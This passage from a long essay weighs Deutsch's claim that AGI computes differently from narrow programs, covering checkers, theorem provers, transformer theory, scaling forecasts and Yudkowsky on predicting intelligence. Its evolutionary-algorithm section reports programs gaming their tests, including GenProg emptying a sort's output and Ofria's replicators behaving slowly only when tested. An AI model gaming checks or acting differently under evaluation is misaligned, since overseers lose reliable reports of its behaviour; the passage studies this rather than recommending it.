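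The program recorded how strongly each feature correlated with errors of this kind. A feature whose correlation was three times another's got 2³, or 8, times the weight. After each move, the feature with the weakest correlation got a mark against it. A feature with eight marks went to the back of a queue, and the feature at the front took its place.

For practice, the program played against a version of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game. If the learning version won, the fixed version took over its weights. If the learning version lost three times, the program set that version's largest adjustable weight to zero, in case small changes could no longer improve its play. In an early series of 28 games, the program discarded and replaced 29 different features. Samuel also tried storing positions with their scores. After saving about 53,000 positions, the program played very good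 openings, but its middle game was not much better than before.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener cited game-playing programs as evidence that machines can go beyond the limitations of their designers. He reported that these programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, and that people who had played against them found originality in the programs' tactics and choice of weights. He also warned that people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished.

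Samuel disagreed in the same journal four months later. He wrote that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). In his view, any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had supplied.

Samuel had supplied the rules of the game, the goal, the features and a method of adjusting the weights. These and the games the program played determined the weights, just as the rules of multiplication determine the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, but Samuel did not know what the weights would be. His computer, an IBM 704, carried out tens of thousands of instructions a second, so a person working through one instruction a second would have needed more than 20 years to find out what the program learned in ten hours.

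The weights were therefore unforeseen, and perhaps computationally irreducible, although nobody has proved that. They were not conceptually new, because the program could weigh only the features Samuel had listed. He wanted it to generate its own features but found no satisfactory way to make it do so. He also admitted that checkers experts seemed to use some concepts he could not define. The program didn't have to be very good to beat him, either. It could easily defeat novices, but the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* rejects the impression that it had "solved" checkers.

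### Theorem provers

A theorem prover is a program that searches for formal proofs. One of the best-known successes of these programs concerned the laws of "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In ordinary logic, the order and grouping of statements joined by + make no difference, and the following equation is true:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

In the 1930s, the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether these facts imply all the other laws of "or" and "not", including n(n(x)) = x. Mathematicians could not answer this for about sixty years. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP searched for about eight days and proved that these facts do imply the other laws.

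Until EQP finished, nobody knew whether it would ever find a proof. No general method could have settled this beforehand, because whether a statement follows from given axioms is undecidable. EQP also relied on work by Steve Winker, who had already shown that proving a simpler statement would be enough.

Whether the proof was conceptually new is debatable. It consisted of equations in the same symbols as Robbins's question, and anyone could check them one at a time. But mathematicians found it hard to see why the proof worked, and some rewrote it to make it easier to follow. As with the gliders, people had to do further work to extract an idea from a correct output.

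### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a set of designs, often random ones. It scores them, copies the best with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats. The programmer decides how to score the designs and how they can vary. Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2020) collected dozens of unexpected results in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

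In one case, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by how fast they moved along the ground. He hoped they would evolve to walk or crawl. Instead, some became tall towers that fell over, because a falling tower picks up speed, and some turned the fall into a somersault. Sims solved the problem by letting the creatures fall before measuring their speed.

Another case involved GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. Researchers gave it a program that was supposed to sort lists, and tested whether the numbers in the output were in the right order. GenProg changed the program to always output an empty list, which passed the test because it had no numbers in the wrong order.

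Charles Ofria studied small programs that copied themselves inside a computer. He wanted to block any mutation that sped up copying, so he tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs still became faster. Some had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs that appeared only in the test. Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as elsewhere. Programs then evolved that used these inputs to perform the actions that sped up copying only some of the time, so a mutant could by chance be slow during the test and fast afterwards.

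In each case, the researchers had specified a test, and the results passed it in ways they had not foreseen. Someone who knows the starting number of the pseudo-random generator could repeat such a run exactly, so the results need not be random in the strict sense. The ideas behind them were hardly new either. Sims already knew that towers fall over, and Ofria knew that animals sometimes play dead, but neither had thought to apply what he knew.

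### Deutsch's additional property

These examples show that narrow programs can have unforeseeable outputs, which Deutsch does not deny. He makes the further claim about an AGI that nobody can prove from its initial state what it will never think, "short of running it".

Samuel's program shows that this property differs from being hard to predict. Its weights surprised him, but many of its exclusions (true statements about what it will never do) are easy to prove by reading the program. It will never make an illegal move, score a position by a feature not on Samuel's list, or start to count the loss of its own pieces as an advantage. If all ordinary programs were like this, Deutsch would have found a real difference between them and an AGI.

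### Exclusions that nobody can prove

Some ordinary programs are not like this. Suppose someone numbers all the programs that run without input and writes another program, the lister, that runs them all in parallel, as in Levin search. Whenever one of them stops, the lister prints its number. If program 12 runs forever, the lister will never print 12, and this is one of the lister's exclusions.

Some of the lister's exclusions are easy to prove, for example if program 12 just repeats one instruction forever. But proving that the lister will never print a program's number amounts to proving that the program runs forever, and the halting theorem implies that no sound proof system, meaning one that proves only true statements, can do this for every program that runs forever. Each such system misses infinitely many exclusions. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them as axioms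 and get a sound system that proves every exclusion, which the theorem rules out.

If Deutsch means that an AGI has some exclusions that nobody can prove, the lister has the same property, even though it is a short program with no ideas or objectives of its own.

He might mean that hardly any of an AGI's exclusions are provable. An ordinary program can have this property too, as shown by a construction that the logician Emil Post published in 1944. Post's program runs all programs in parallel. The first time program 1 prints a number greater than 2, Post's program prints that number too and ignores program 1 from then on. It does the same for program 2 with numbers greater than 4, program 3 with numbers greater than 6, and so on.

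At least half of all numbers never appear. For instance, only the first 49 programs can contribute a number up to 100, and each contributes at most one, so at least 51 of the first 100 numbers are missing.

For any sound proof system, we can write a program that searches the system's proofs and prints every number that the system proves Post's program will never print. This search program has a place on the list of all programs, say number 5,000. If it ever printed a number greater than 10,000, Post's program would print the first such number too, and the system would have proved something false. So the system cannot prove, for any number above 10,000, that Post's program will never print it, although this is true of infinitely many numbers. The same argument applies to a stronger system, though its search program would have a different place on the list.

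The most extreme interpretation is that there is no output we can prove an AGI will never produce. A program that prints every possible text meets this condition trivially, since it rules nothing out. Deutsch can't easily dismiss the program for that reason, because if people are universal explainers, they don't rule out any explanations either, apart from limits of time and memory.

A programmer can also add an unprovable exclusion to a program without changing what it does, using the same method as in the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose a temperature converter runs another program in the background and will display "axions" if that program ever stops. If the other program runs forever but a given proof system cannot prove that it does, the system cannot prove that the converter will never display "axions" either. The converter still behaves like an ordinary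 one, so it would be strange if it were any closer to general intelligence.

### Finite memory

These arguments assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Without input, a computer with finite memory eventually stops or begins to repeat itself, and after that it computes nothing new.

Input makes this more complicated, but one can still work out every state the computer could reach. One starts with the initial state, marks every state that could come next for any possible input, and repeats this for each newly marked state until there are no new ones. This has to end because the number of states is finite. If a thought doesn't occur in any marked state or sequence of marked states, the computer will never have it.

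The same is probably true of brains. Physicists think that a system of limited size and energy has only finitely many distinguishable states, and Deutsch himself holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. In principle, exhaustive simulation would settle every claim that a real brain or computer will never produce a particular output. The calculation is impossible in practice. Turing cited estimates that a brain stores between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, and even with the lowest estimate, the number of possible states has about three billion digits.

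Deutsch could reply that he excluded this when he wrote "short of running it". But a complete record of the simulation is a proof from the initial state, though an enormously long one. To keep his claim for finite machines, he would have to say that no proof is much shorter than the record. His claim would then be about computational irreducibility, which ordinary programs probably have too. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method can always determine whether a program with limited memory will ever print a particular word, although nobody has proved this.

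He could also reply that an AGI can get more memory, just as people do with notebooks and computers, since he thinks technology can extend the memory of both. But if we allow an AGI unlimited memory, we should allow it to ordinary programs too, and then the lister and Post's program again have exclusions that can't be proved.

### Thoughts instead of outputs

A better defence is that Deutsch's claim is about what an AGI will never think, whereas the programs above only print things. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge. By this definition, the program that prints every text has no thoughts, so we can prove that it will never think about dark matter, even though it will print every possible page on the subject. The same is true of the converter that might display "axions".

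The lister is a more difficult case for Deutsch. It runs every program, so if an AGI is possible, the lister will run one. Since Deutsch holds that thinking is a form of computation, he should accept that real thinking would take place inside the lister. If nobody can prove what an AGI will never think, nobody can prove what will never be thought inside the lister either. But nobody would use the lister to explain dark matter, because it runs the AGI for only a tiny share of the time and cannot separate the AGI's good explanations from the output of other programs.

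Deutsch could say that the AGI is the thinker and the lister is only the machine it runs on. That is reasonable, but then we have to identify the thinker before we can ask what it will never think. So the property couldn't help us decide whether a program is an AGI, though it might still be true of every AGI.

### An AGI with one provable exclusion

Suppose engineers build an AGI and add a routine that blocks any change to its memory that would store one particular, useless thousand-digit number in decimal notation. The engineers can prove that the AGI's memory will never contain the number in that form. The AGI can still look for an explanation of dark matter, invent a game or refuse to play chess, so it would be odd to say that it had stopped being a general intelligence.

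Deutsch could answer that the engineers have blocked only a string of digits, not an idea, because the AGI can still think of the number in binary or as the sum of two other numbers. To block the idea, the routine would have to recognise it in every possible form, and Rice's theorem suggests that no routine could do this without mistakes. To be sure of blocking the idea, the engineers would have to block everything the routine couldn't clear, including many harmless ideas. If they tried to exclude every thought of disobedience, for example, the AGI might also lose the ability to understand history, politics or children. This is the strongest argument for Deutsch's view.

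But some exclusions would matter much less. Someone blind from birth may never be able to imagine the colour red, but she can still become a physicist and learn how light works. If a neurologist could prove from a brain scan that she would never imagine it, the proof would not make her less intelligent. Engineers could keep adding exclusions to an AGI, first for a few numbers, then for some games and eventually for whole sciences. At some point it would stop being general, but probably not at the first exclusion they could prove.

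## Do general neural networks compute differently from narrow ones?

Samuel's checkers program could evaluate a position only by the features on his list, but neural networks have no such list. Developers train some for narrow tasks, such as finding tumours in scans, and others for broad ones, such as continuing any text. In both cases, nobody writes the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Language models may not be AGIs, but they are far more general than a tumour classifier. If generality required a different kind of computation, one might expect some sign of it in how language models work.

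### How training replaces written rules

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. People write three things:

- The architecture is the formula itself, without the values of the weights.
- The training objective measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. This measure is the loss.
- The update rule changes the weights to reduce the loss.

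Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, w, which starts at 1. For the input 2, the network outputs 2, but the trainers want 6. If the loss is the square of the error, it is (2 − 6)², or 16. The usual update rule, gradient descent, calculates the slope of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. The slope here is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2, or −16, so increasing w slightly would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the rule adds 0.1 × 16, or 1.6, to w. The network then outputs 5.2, and the loss falls to 0.64.

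Developers can train a tumour classifier the same way, but it has millions of weights. They give it scans that doctors have labelled, and the update rule adjusts every weight a little after each group of scans. Eventually the network gives the right answer for most scans, including new ones. Nobody wrote a rule such as "answer yes if the shadow has a ragged edge", and the developers often don't know whether the network uses one.

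This complicates Deutsch's claim that someone can specify the function of every existing program. Deutsch is right in the sense that the developers listed the answers for the training scans, and a biopsy can test the network's answer for a new one. But if the network mistakes a harmless cyst for a tumour, it has still calculated its formula correctly, and nobody specified that output. The temperature converter's specification is practically the same as its program, whereas the classifier's specification describes what its developers wanted, and its weights determine what it does.

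Even narrow networks have no written rules for their outputs, so the lack of such rules would not by itself make an AGI different from existing software.

### A chess network and a language model

Nearly all language models use an architecture called the transformer, which also works for narrow tasks. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained one to play chess without looking ahead. They took 10 million games played on Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to reproduce these estimates from the position and the move alone.

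To choose a move, the network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move separately, and a few lines of ordinary code select the highest estimate. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. This may be because people resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing when the network is slow to finish them off.

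The network could not have played this well just by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training.

Some of its behaviour did come from written rules. Ruoss and colleagues restricted it to legal moves, so anyone can prove that the complete program never makes an illegal move, but the proof depends on the code around the network and not on the weights. When they tested a smaller version without this restriction, its highest-rated move was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary positions, because training had never corrected its estimates for illegal moves. They also used Stockfish to choose the move once the game was practically won, so the program was not entirely free of search.

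Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define one pass through a transformer as a series of operations that applies equally to chess and language:

1. Embedding: the network turns each symbol of the input into a list of numbers, which also reflects the symbol's position.
2. Attention: for each position, the network scores how relevant other positions are and takes a weighted average of information from them. If three positions contain 10, 20 and 30 and have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 14.
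3. Activation: the network combines this average with the position's own list, using more weights and a simple fixed function.
4. Output: after repeating the second and third operations in every layer, the network turns the final numbers into a score for each possible answer.

Many of the details are the same too. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of fairly standard language models trained at Apple. The largest had 17 billion weights, about 63 times as many as the chess network.

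| | Chess network | Apple's language models |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 77 characters that describe the position, and a move | Up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Attention | Each symbol can use information from all the others | Each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens |
| Activation | A function called SwiGLU | The same function |
| Output | A probability for each of 128 ranges of the chance of winning | A probability for each of about 150,000 tokens |
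| Training data | 15.3 billion estimates from Stockfish | Up to 350 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics |
| Next step | Code compares the legal moves | Code adds a token to the text and runs the network again |

Developers have turned a general network into a narrow one. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a chess program that started with the weights of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Only the embeddings were new, because chess moves are not English words, and training then adapted the other weights to chess. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that nobody had built for chess. It reached a rating of 1755 against programs, well below their own network but good enough to beat many club players.

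Narrow networks can also have specialised parts. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, changed how attention represents the squares of the board. This let their network match earlier grandmaster-level transformers, which used a general design, with a thirtieth of the computation.

The larger differences are in the data, the size of the network and what developers do after the initial training. A language model's training data covers medicine, law, cooking and chess, so one set of weights has to work for all of them. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to math problems. They may also connect it to tools. When the model writes a request for a calculation or a web search, another program runs it and adds the result to the text.

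To choose a move, the chess network runs about 30 times, once for each legal move, but no run uses the result of another. A language model reads its own earlier output each time it runs, so it can build on intermediate results, which affects what it can compute.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can compute if it has to answer immediately. They compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. For example, a gate that checks whether at least three of its five inputs are 1 computes their majority vote.

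The number of gates in these circuits can grow with the length of the input, though no faster than some fixed power of it, but the number of layers has to stay the same. Computer scientists call the problems they can solve TC⁰. Multiplication is one of them, because most of the work can happen at the same time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can't solve anything outside TC⁰ in one pass. Its attention can use information from every part of the input at once, but its number of layers is fixed. The chess network has 16 layers whether the position is simple or complicated, and a language model has the same number of layers for a short question as for a whole book.

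Some problems seem to need a long series of steps. Suppose there is a ball under the second of five cups, and someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3. The ball moves to cup 5, then to cup 1, stays there during the third swap and ends up under cup 3. A person can follow any number of swaps by remembering one number. Most computer scientists believe that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can do this for arbitrarily long lists of swaps, although nobody has proved it. (Five is the smallest number of cups for which the problem seems to be this hard.)

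The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have a limited number of digits, which can grow slowly with the length of the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the result to far more digits than any real computer uses. But this limit on transformers only concerns exact answers for inputs of unlimited length. A large transformer might follow a hundred swaps perfectly and fail only on much longer lists.

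### What changes when it writes out intermediate steps

A transformer that can write before it answers needs no extra layers to follow the cups. It can write "5, 1, 1, 3", working out each number from only the previous number and the next swap. Language models often do something similar when they solve a problem by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought.

In their 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. The answer depends on how the number of intermediate steps grows with n, the length of the input:

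| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve | Number of steps if n is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ | 0 |
| About log n | At most the problems that a program can solve if its memory has room for only a few numbers as large as n | About 10 |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once, such as the cups, and possibly some harder ones | About 1,000 |
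| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² |

For example, finding out whether a driver can get from one address to another through a network of one-way streets is a problem in P. Under standard assumptions, a transformer can't always solve it in one pass or with about log n steps, but it can with about n² steps.

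Merrill and Sabharwal proved that intermediate steps make transformers this powerful by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Their proof relies on a slightly idealised transformer whose attention gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest. They showed that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

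These results suggest that intermediate steps change the kind of computation a network can do, since for some problems no amount of extra width or training can replace them (assuming the usual conjectures are true). As in Babbage's step from the Difference Engine to the Analytical Engine, the change comes from a small addition, which here is letting the network read its own output. But this change doesn't separate narrow programs from general ones. A general language model that has to answer with a single token is subject to the same limit as a multiplication circuit. A small transformer trained only to follow cups, and allowed to write down each position, would do something the language model probably can't do in one pass, even though it would be useless for anything else.

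Ordinary programs had this ability long before transformers. A programmer can write a loop that tracks the cups in a few lines, and Samuel's checkers program used loops throughout. The theorems also have little relevance to chess on a normal board, because describing a position never takes more than 77 characters.

### What developers can predict before training

Nobody writes the rules inside a language model, but developers can predict some things about it before they train it, including its loss. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. If the model gives that token a probability of 1/4, the loss is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. A probability of 1 would give a loss of 0.

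Researchers had found by 2020 that the average loss falls smoothly as developers use larger models and more data. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 by fitting a curve to much smaller models, each of which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The curve was

L = aCᵇ + c,

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI estimated from the smaller models. The exponent b is negative, so the loss gets closer to c as the computation increases. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, from models that used a thousandth of the computation. The average over many problems improved smoothly, but on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones.

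Predicting a model's abilities is harder than predicting its loss. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as three-digit arithmetic, that small models almost completely lacked and that appeared quite suddenly in larger ones. If the researchers were right, developers could not have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers sees a sudden new ability, even though the share of correct digits improved gradually.

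This explains some of the jumps but perhaps not all. Krajewski and colleagues cite other work that found real changes in performance once the loss falls below a certain level. Even a jump caused by the scoring can matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is usually useless.

Krajewski and colleagues tried to predict scores directly from the amount of computation. They trained models in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve sets of questions, which included science, mathematics and programming. They found that a simple formula fitted the results well:

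−log Q = A / Cᵅ,

where Q is the fraction of correct answers (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice questions), C is the computation, and A and α are constants for each set of questions. For example, if a model answers 50% of the questions correctly and α is 0.3, then a model with 6.7 times the computation should answer about 68% correctly.

The formula, fitted to smaller models, predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. This is good accuracy, but OpenAI's programming forecast covered a much larger gap in computation, a factor of a thousand.

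Other abilities don't follow a single formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves with scale on some tasks, but levels off or gets worse on others. It trains another neural network to predict a model's task performance from its earlier scores and losses. The average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. This method needs results from early in a model's training, so it can't predict performance before training starts.

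Training after the main run makes prediction even harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this later training can greatly change a model's performance, so two models that used the same amount of computation in the main run can end up with very different abilities. The paper therefore estimates roughly the best score that a given amount of initial computation makes possible, instead of a single expected score.

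Narrow networks improve with size in much the same way. Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks solved 88.9% of the puzzles with 9 million weights, 94.5% with 136 million and 95.4% with 270 million. Developers may find it easier to predict one chess score than every ability of a language model, but mostly because there are so many abilities to predict.

None of these forecasts predicts the answers themselves. If developers predict that a model will solve 70% of a set of problems, they may not know which problems it will solve, or how. They are like the physicist who predicts only that she will have a new theory by Friday. The forecasts also work only for questions that people already know how to mark, so they don't cover problems like explaining dark matter.

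### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A more obvious kind of unpredictability is that a language model can give different answers to the same question. This happens mainly because the software usually chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities the network calculates. If "Queens" has a probability of 60% and "New" has 40%, the software will choose "New" in about two runs out of five. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always chooses the most likely token, so the answers should be identical.

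In practice, a language model's answers to the same prompt often differ, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens, and then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

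The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it first adds the two 4s together and then adds 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Such small errors usually don't matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, an error can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two answers can become completely different.

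Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of hardware and settings. For one model, accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or about three problems, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The variation almost disappeared when the calculations used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

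Researchers at Thinking Machines concluded that the order of additions varied with the number of other users. Servers process several people's requests together, and the size of the group affects how the graphics chip divides up the additions. Yuan and colleagues had attributed the variation to the many parts of a chip that work at once and finish at different times, but the Thinking Machines researchers pointed out that a chip normally gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same multiplication. When they rewrote the operations so that the size of the group made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of their method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

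The number format a model uses can also change its answers. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two common 16-bit formats and found that 49% to 100% of prompts got different answers, depending on the model and the task. Repeated runs within each format were identical. In one test, 59 of 100 prompts got different answers, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens were exactly tied in one of the formats.

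Training can be repeatable too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two reinforcement learning runs on the same model produced identical curves.

This randomness therefore comes from how people run the network, and they can remove it if they accept slower answers. A language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still write about Feynman or solve a mathematical problem. Chess networks can be run with randomness too. Ruoss and colleagues added a little to their network's first five moves on Lichess so that opponents could not beat it by repeating an old game. Since an AGI would not need randomness either, this kind of unpredictability does not show that general intelligence requires a different kind of computation.

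### What shared operations prove

Someone who believes in a difference in kind could reply that the comparison between chess and language could not have found one, because every program on a laptop uses the same small set of basic operations. A spreadsheet and a chess engine both add numbers, compare them and move them around in memory, but they work in different ways. Deutsch expects an AGI to be new only in how it arranges these operations.

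Two transformers with the same architecture differ only in their weights, but training could in principle produce very different algorithms in them, just as one computer can run very different programs by storing different numbers in memory. Researchers would have to find out what the weights do to know whether the algorithms differ, because both networks would use attention either way.

GPT-2's weights were a useful starting point for chess, which is slightly better evidence that the learned algorithms have something in common. It is still weak evidence, because the weights may only have been a better starting point than random numbers. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess games are not decisive either, because a phone that can play chess and translate French may use two programs that have almost nothing in common.

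General and narrow transformers share the same basic operations, so they also share the limits those operations impose. Every transformer is restricted to TC⁰ in one pass, so no choice of weights can give a general network abilities outside TC⁰ unless it takes more steps. Within that limit, one network can still be very flexible. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that takes a description of any TC⁰ circuit, together with an input, and computes the circuit's output. It can follow new instructions without any change to its weights, much as a universal computer runs new programs, though someone still has to write the instructions.

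This limit disappears once a transformer can write as many intermediate steps as it needs and has enough memory to read them. It can then imitate any Turing machine, so its architecture no longer rules out any algorithm, including whatever algorithm an AGI would use. The similarity between chess networks and language models therefore does not refute Deutsch. But because their basic operations are the same, if language models have taken a step towards general intelligence that chess networks have not, it must be in what they learned or in how people use them.

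## What separates intelligence from mere unpredictability?

A program that uses a radiation detector to pick letters at random is as hard to predict as any program can be. A physicist's next sentence is easier to guess, since it will probably be in a known language and may well be about physics. If unpredictability were a measure of intelligence, the random program would be more intelligent than the physicist, so intelligence must involve something else. A good account of it should distinguish the physicist from the random program and, if it is to support Deutsch, from a chess engine as well.

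### Predictable results from unpredictable moves

In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what he was predicting when he called the chess champion Garry Kasparov highly intelligent. He could predict that Kasparov would win, but not what his next move would be. Anyone who could always predict Kasparov's moves could play at least as well as Kasparov by making the same moves. Yudkowsky's guess about the next move would also be the same for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, because in both cases he could only guess at the best move.

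His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, and he doesn't need to know where the drive starts, but he can predict that they will arrive. This prediction is unusual because it works only for the end of the drive. By contrast, if a coin shows heads and someone turns it over once a minute, the simple rule that gives the side it will show after 100 minutes also gives the side it will show at every earlier minute. Predicting the arrival depends on knowing that the friend wants to get to the airport and can find the way.

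Yudkowsky also imagined a chess program that picks its moves at random, using his own estimates of how likely Kasparov would be to make each legal move in a given position. He would be exactly as unsure of the program's next move as of Kasparov's, but he would lose to Kasparov and easily beat the program. Suppose that in each position he gives a total probability of 5% to moves that would throw the game away, because he can't rule out that Kasparov would see something in them. Over 40 moves, the program has an 87% chance of making at least one such move. Kasparov would play a move that looks terrible only if it was better than it looked. An opponent should therefore be worried by a surprising move from Kasparov but encouraged by one from the program.

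The best-known surprising move by a computer is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but the move convinced him that it was creative.

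A move's low probability does not by itself show intelligence. AlphaGo put the odds of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000, but a program choosing at random among the roughly 325 free points would have played it about 30 times as often as a human would. Most moves that people avoid are bad, and this one impressed them because it helped AlphaGo win. Lee Sedol won his only game of the match with the help of a move that Google gave the same odds.

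Unpredictable steps can lead to a predictable result even without intelligence. A pinball bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole at the bottom, and someone who plays chess by choosing legal moves at random will lose. In these cases, the odds of each step are enough to predict the result. They are not enough in Kasparov's case, because a weak player would assign the same odds to his moves as to those of the program that imitates him, yet the two get opposite results.

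A thermostat is more like Kasparov. We can't predict when it will turn the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. But we can predict that the room will stay at about 20°C, because the thermostat, like the driver, adjusts to whatever happens. If thermostats meet the condition, it gives us a scale rather than a boundary between intelligence and everything else. Kasparov is far above a thermostat on that scale because his goal is much harder to reach. Yudkowsky accepts this and prefers to speak of an "optimization process", a term he also applies to natural selection.

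On a scale of how confidently we can predict that something will achieve its goal, a random-number generator is at the bottom and a strong chess engine is near the top, because the engine is almost certain to beat any human player. A scientist's success is harder to predict. Nobody can confidently predict that a physicist who works on dark matter will explain it, and Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy without making gold. We can predict only more modest things, such as that the physicist's calculations will contain fewer mistakes than a beginner's. As a test of general intelligence, this scale would rank the engine above the scientist.

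Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a difference that this ranking leaves out. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she can easily predict its behavior in the wider world. She knows, for example, that it won't knock the board over. A human opponent might do that, offer a bribe or start a conversation about physics. The scientist can surprise people in many more areas than the engine can. But the number of areas can increase one by one, so this difference is also a matter of degree.

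### Does an AGI have a goal that anyone can know?

Yudkowsky explains that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov wants. Deutsch denies that anyone can know in advance what an AGI will want, because it could change its goals. The friend, for example, might persuade his passenger to skip the flight and go to the beach.

Readers of an online forum argued over whether the Kasparov example answers Deutsch. One said that people can know general facts about a system that creates knowledge without knowing what it will create, so they could know that a powerful enough AGI would defeat them without knowing how. A defender of Deutsch agreed that people can predict small amounts of new knowledge in limited areas. For example, a writer who hasn't worked out her whole plot can still predict that she will finish her book. He thought such predictions work because writers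 are familiar, and that people can't make similar predictions about large events that depend on new types of knowledge.

The Kasparov example refutes the claim that nobody can predict anything about a creator of new knowledge, but not the narrower claim Deutsch needs, that nobody can predict the content of new explanations. Forecasting that an AGI would defeat us also requires assuming that it would keep that goal. But a thinker who can revise her goals is still predictable in some ways. For example, most people who accept a dinner invitation turn up, even though they could change their minds.

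### Origination instead of surprise

Lovelace denied that the Analytical Engine could originate anything, and Turing replied that machines often surprised him. To work out what this reply leaves out, Delacroix distinguishes trivial surprises, which happen because people can't remember or calculate everything, from surprises that lead people to question how they understand the world. Turing's hasty calculations produced trivial surprises. A rainbow can cause a much deeper one, but nobody originated the rainbow, so even a deep surprise is not evidence of origination.

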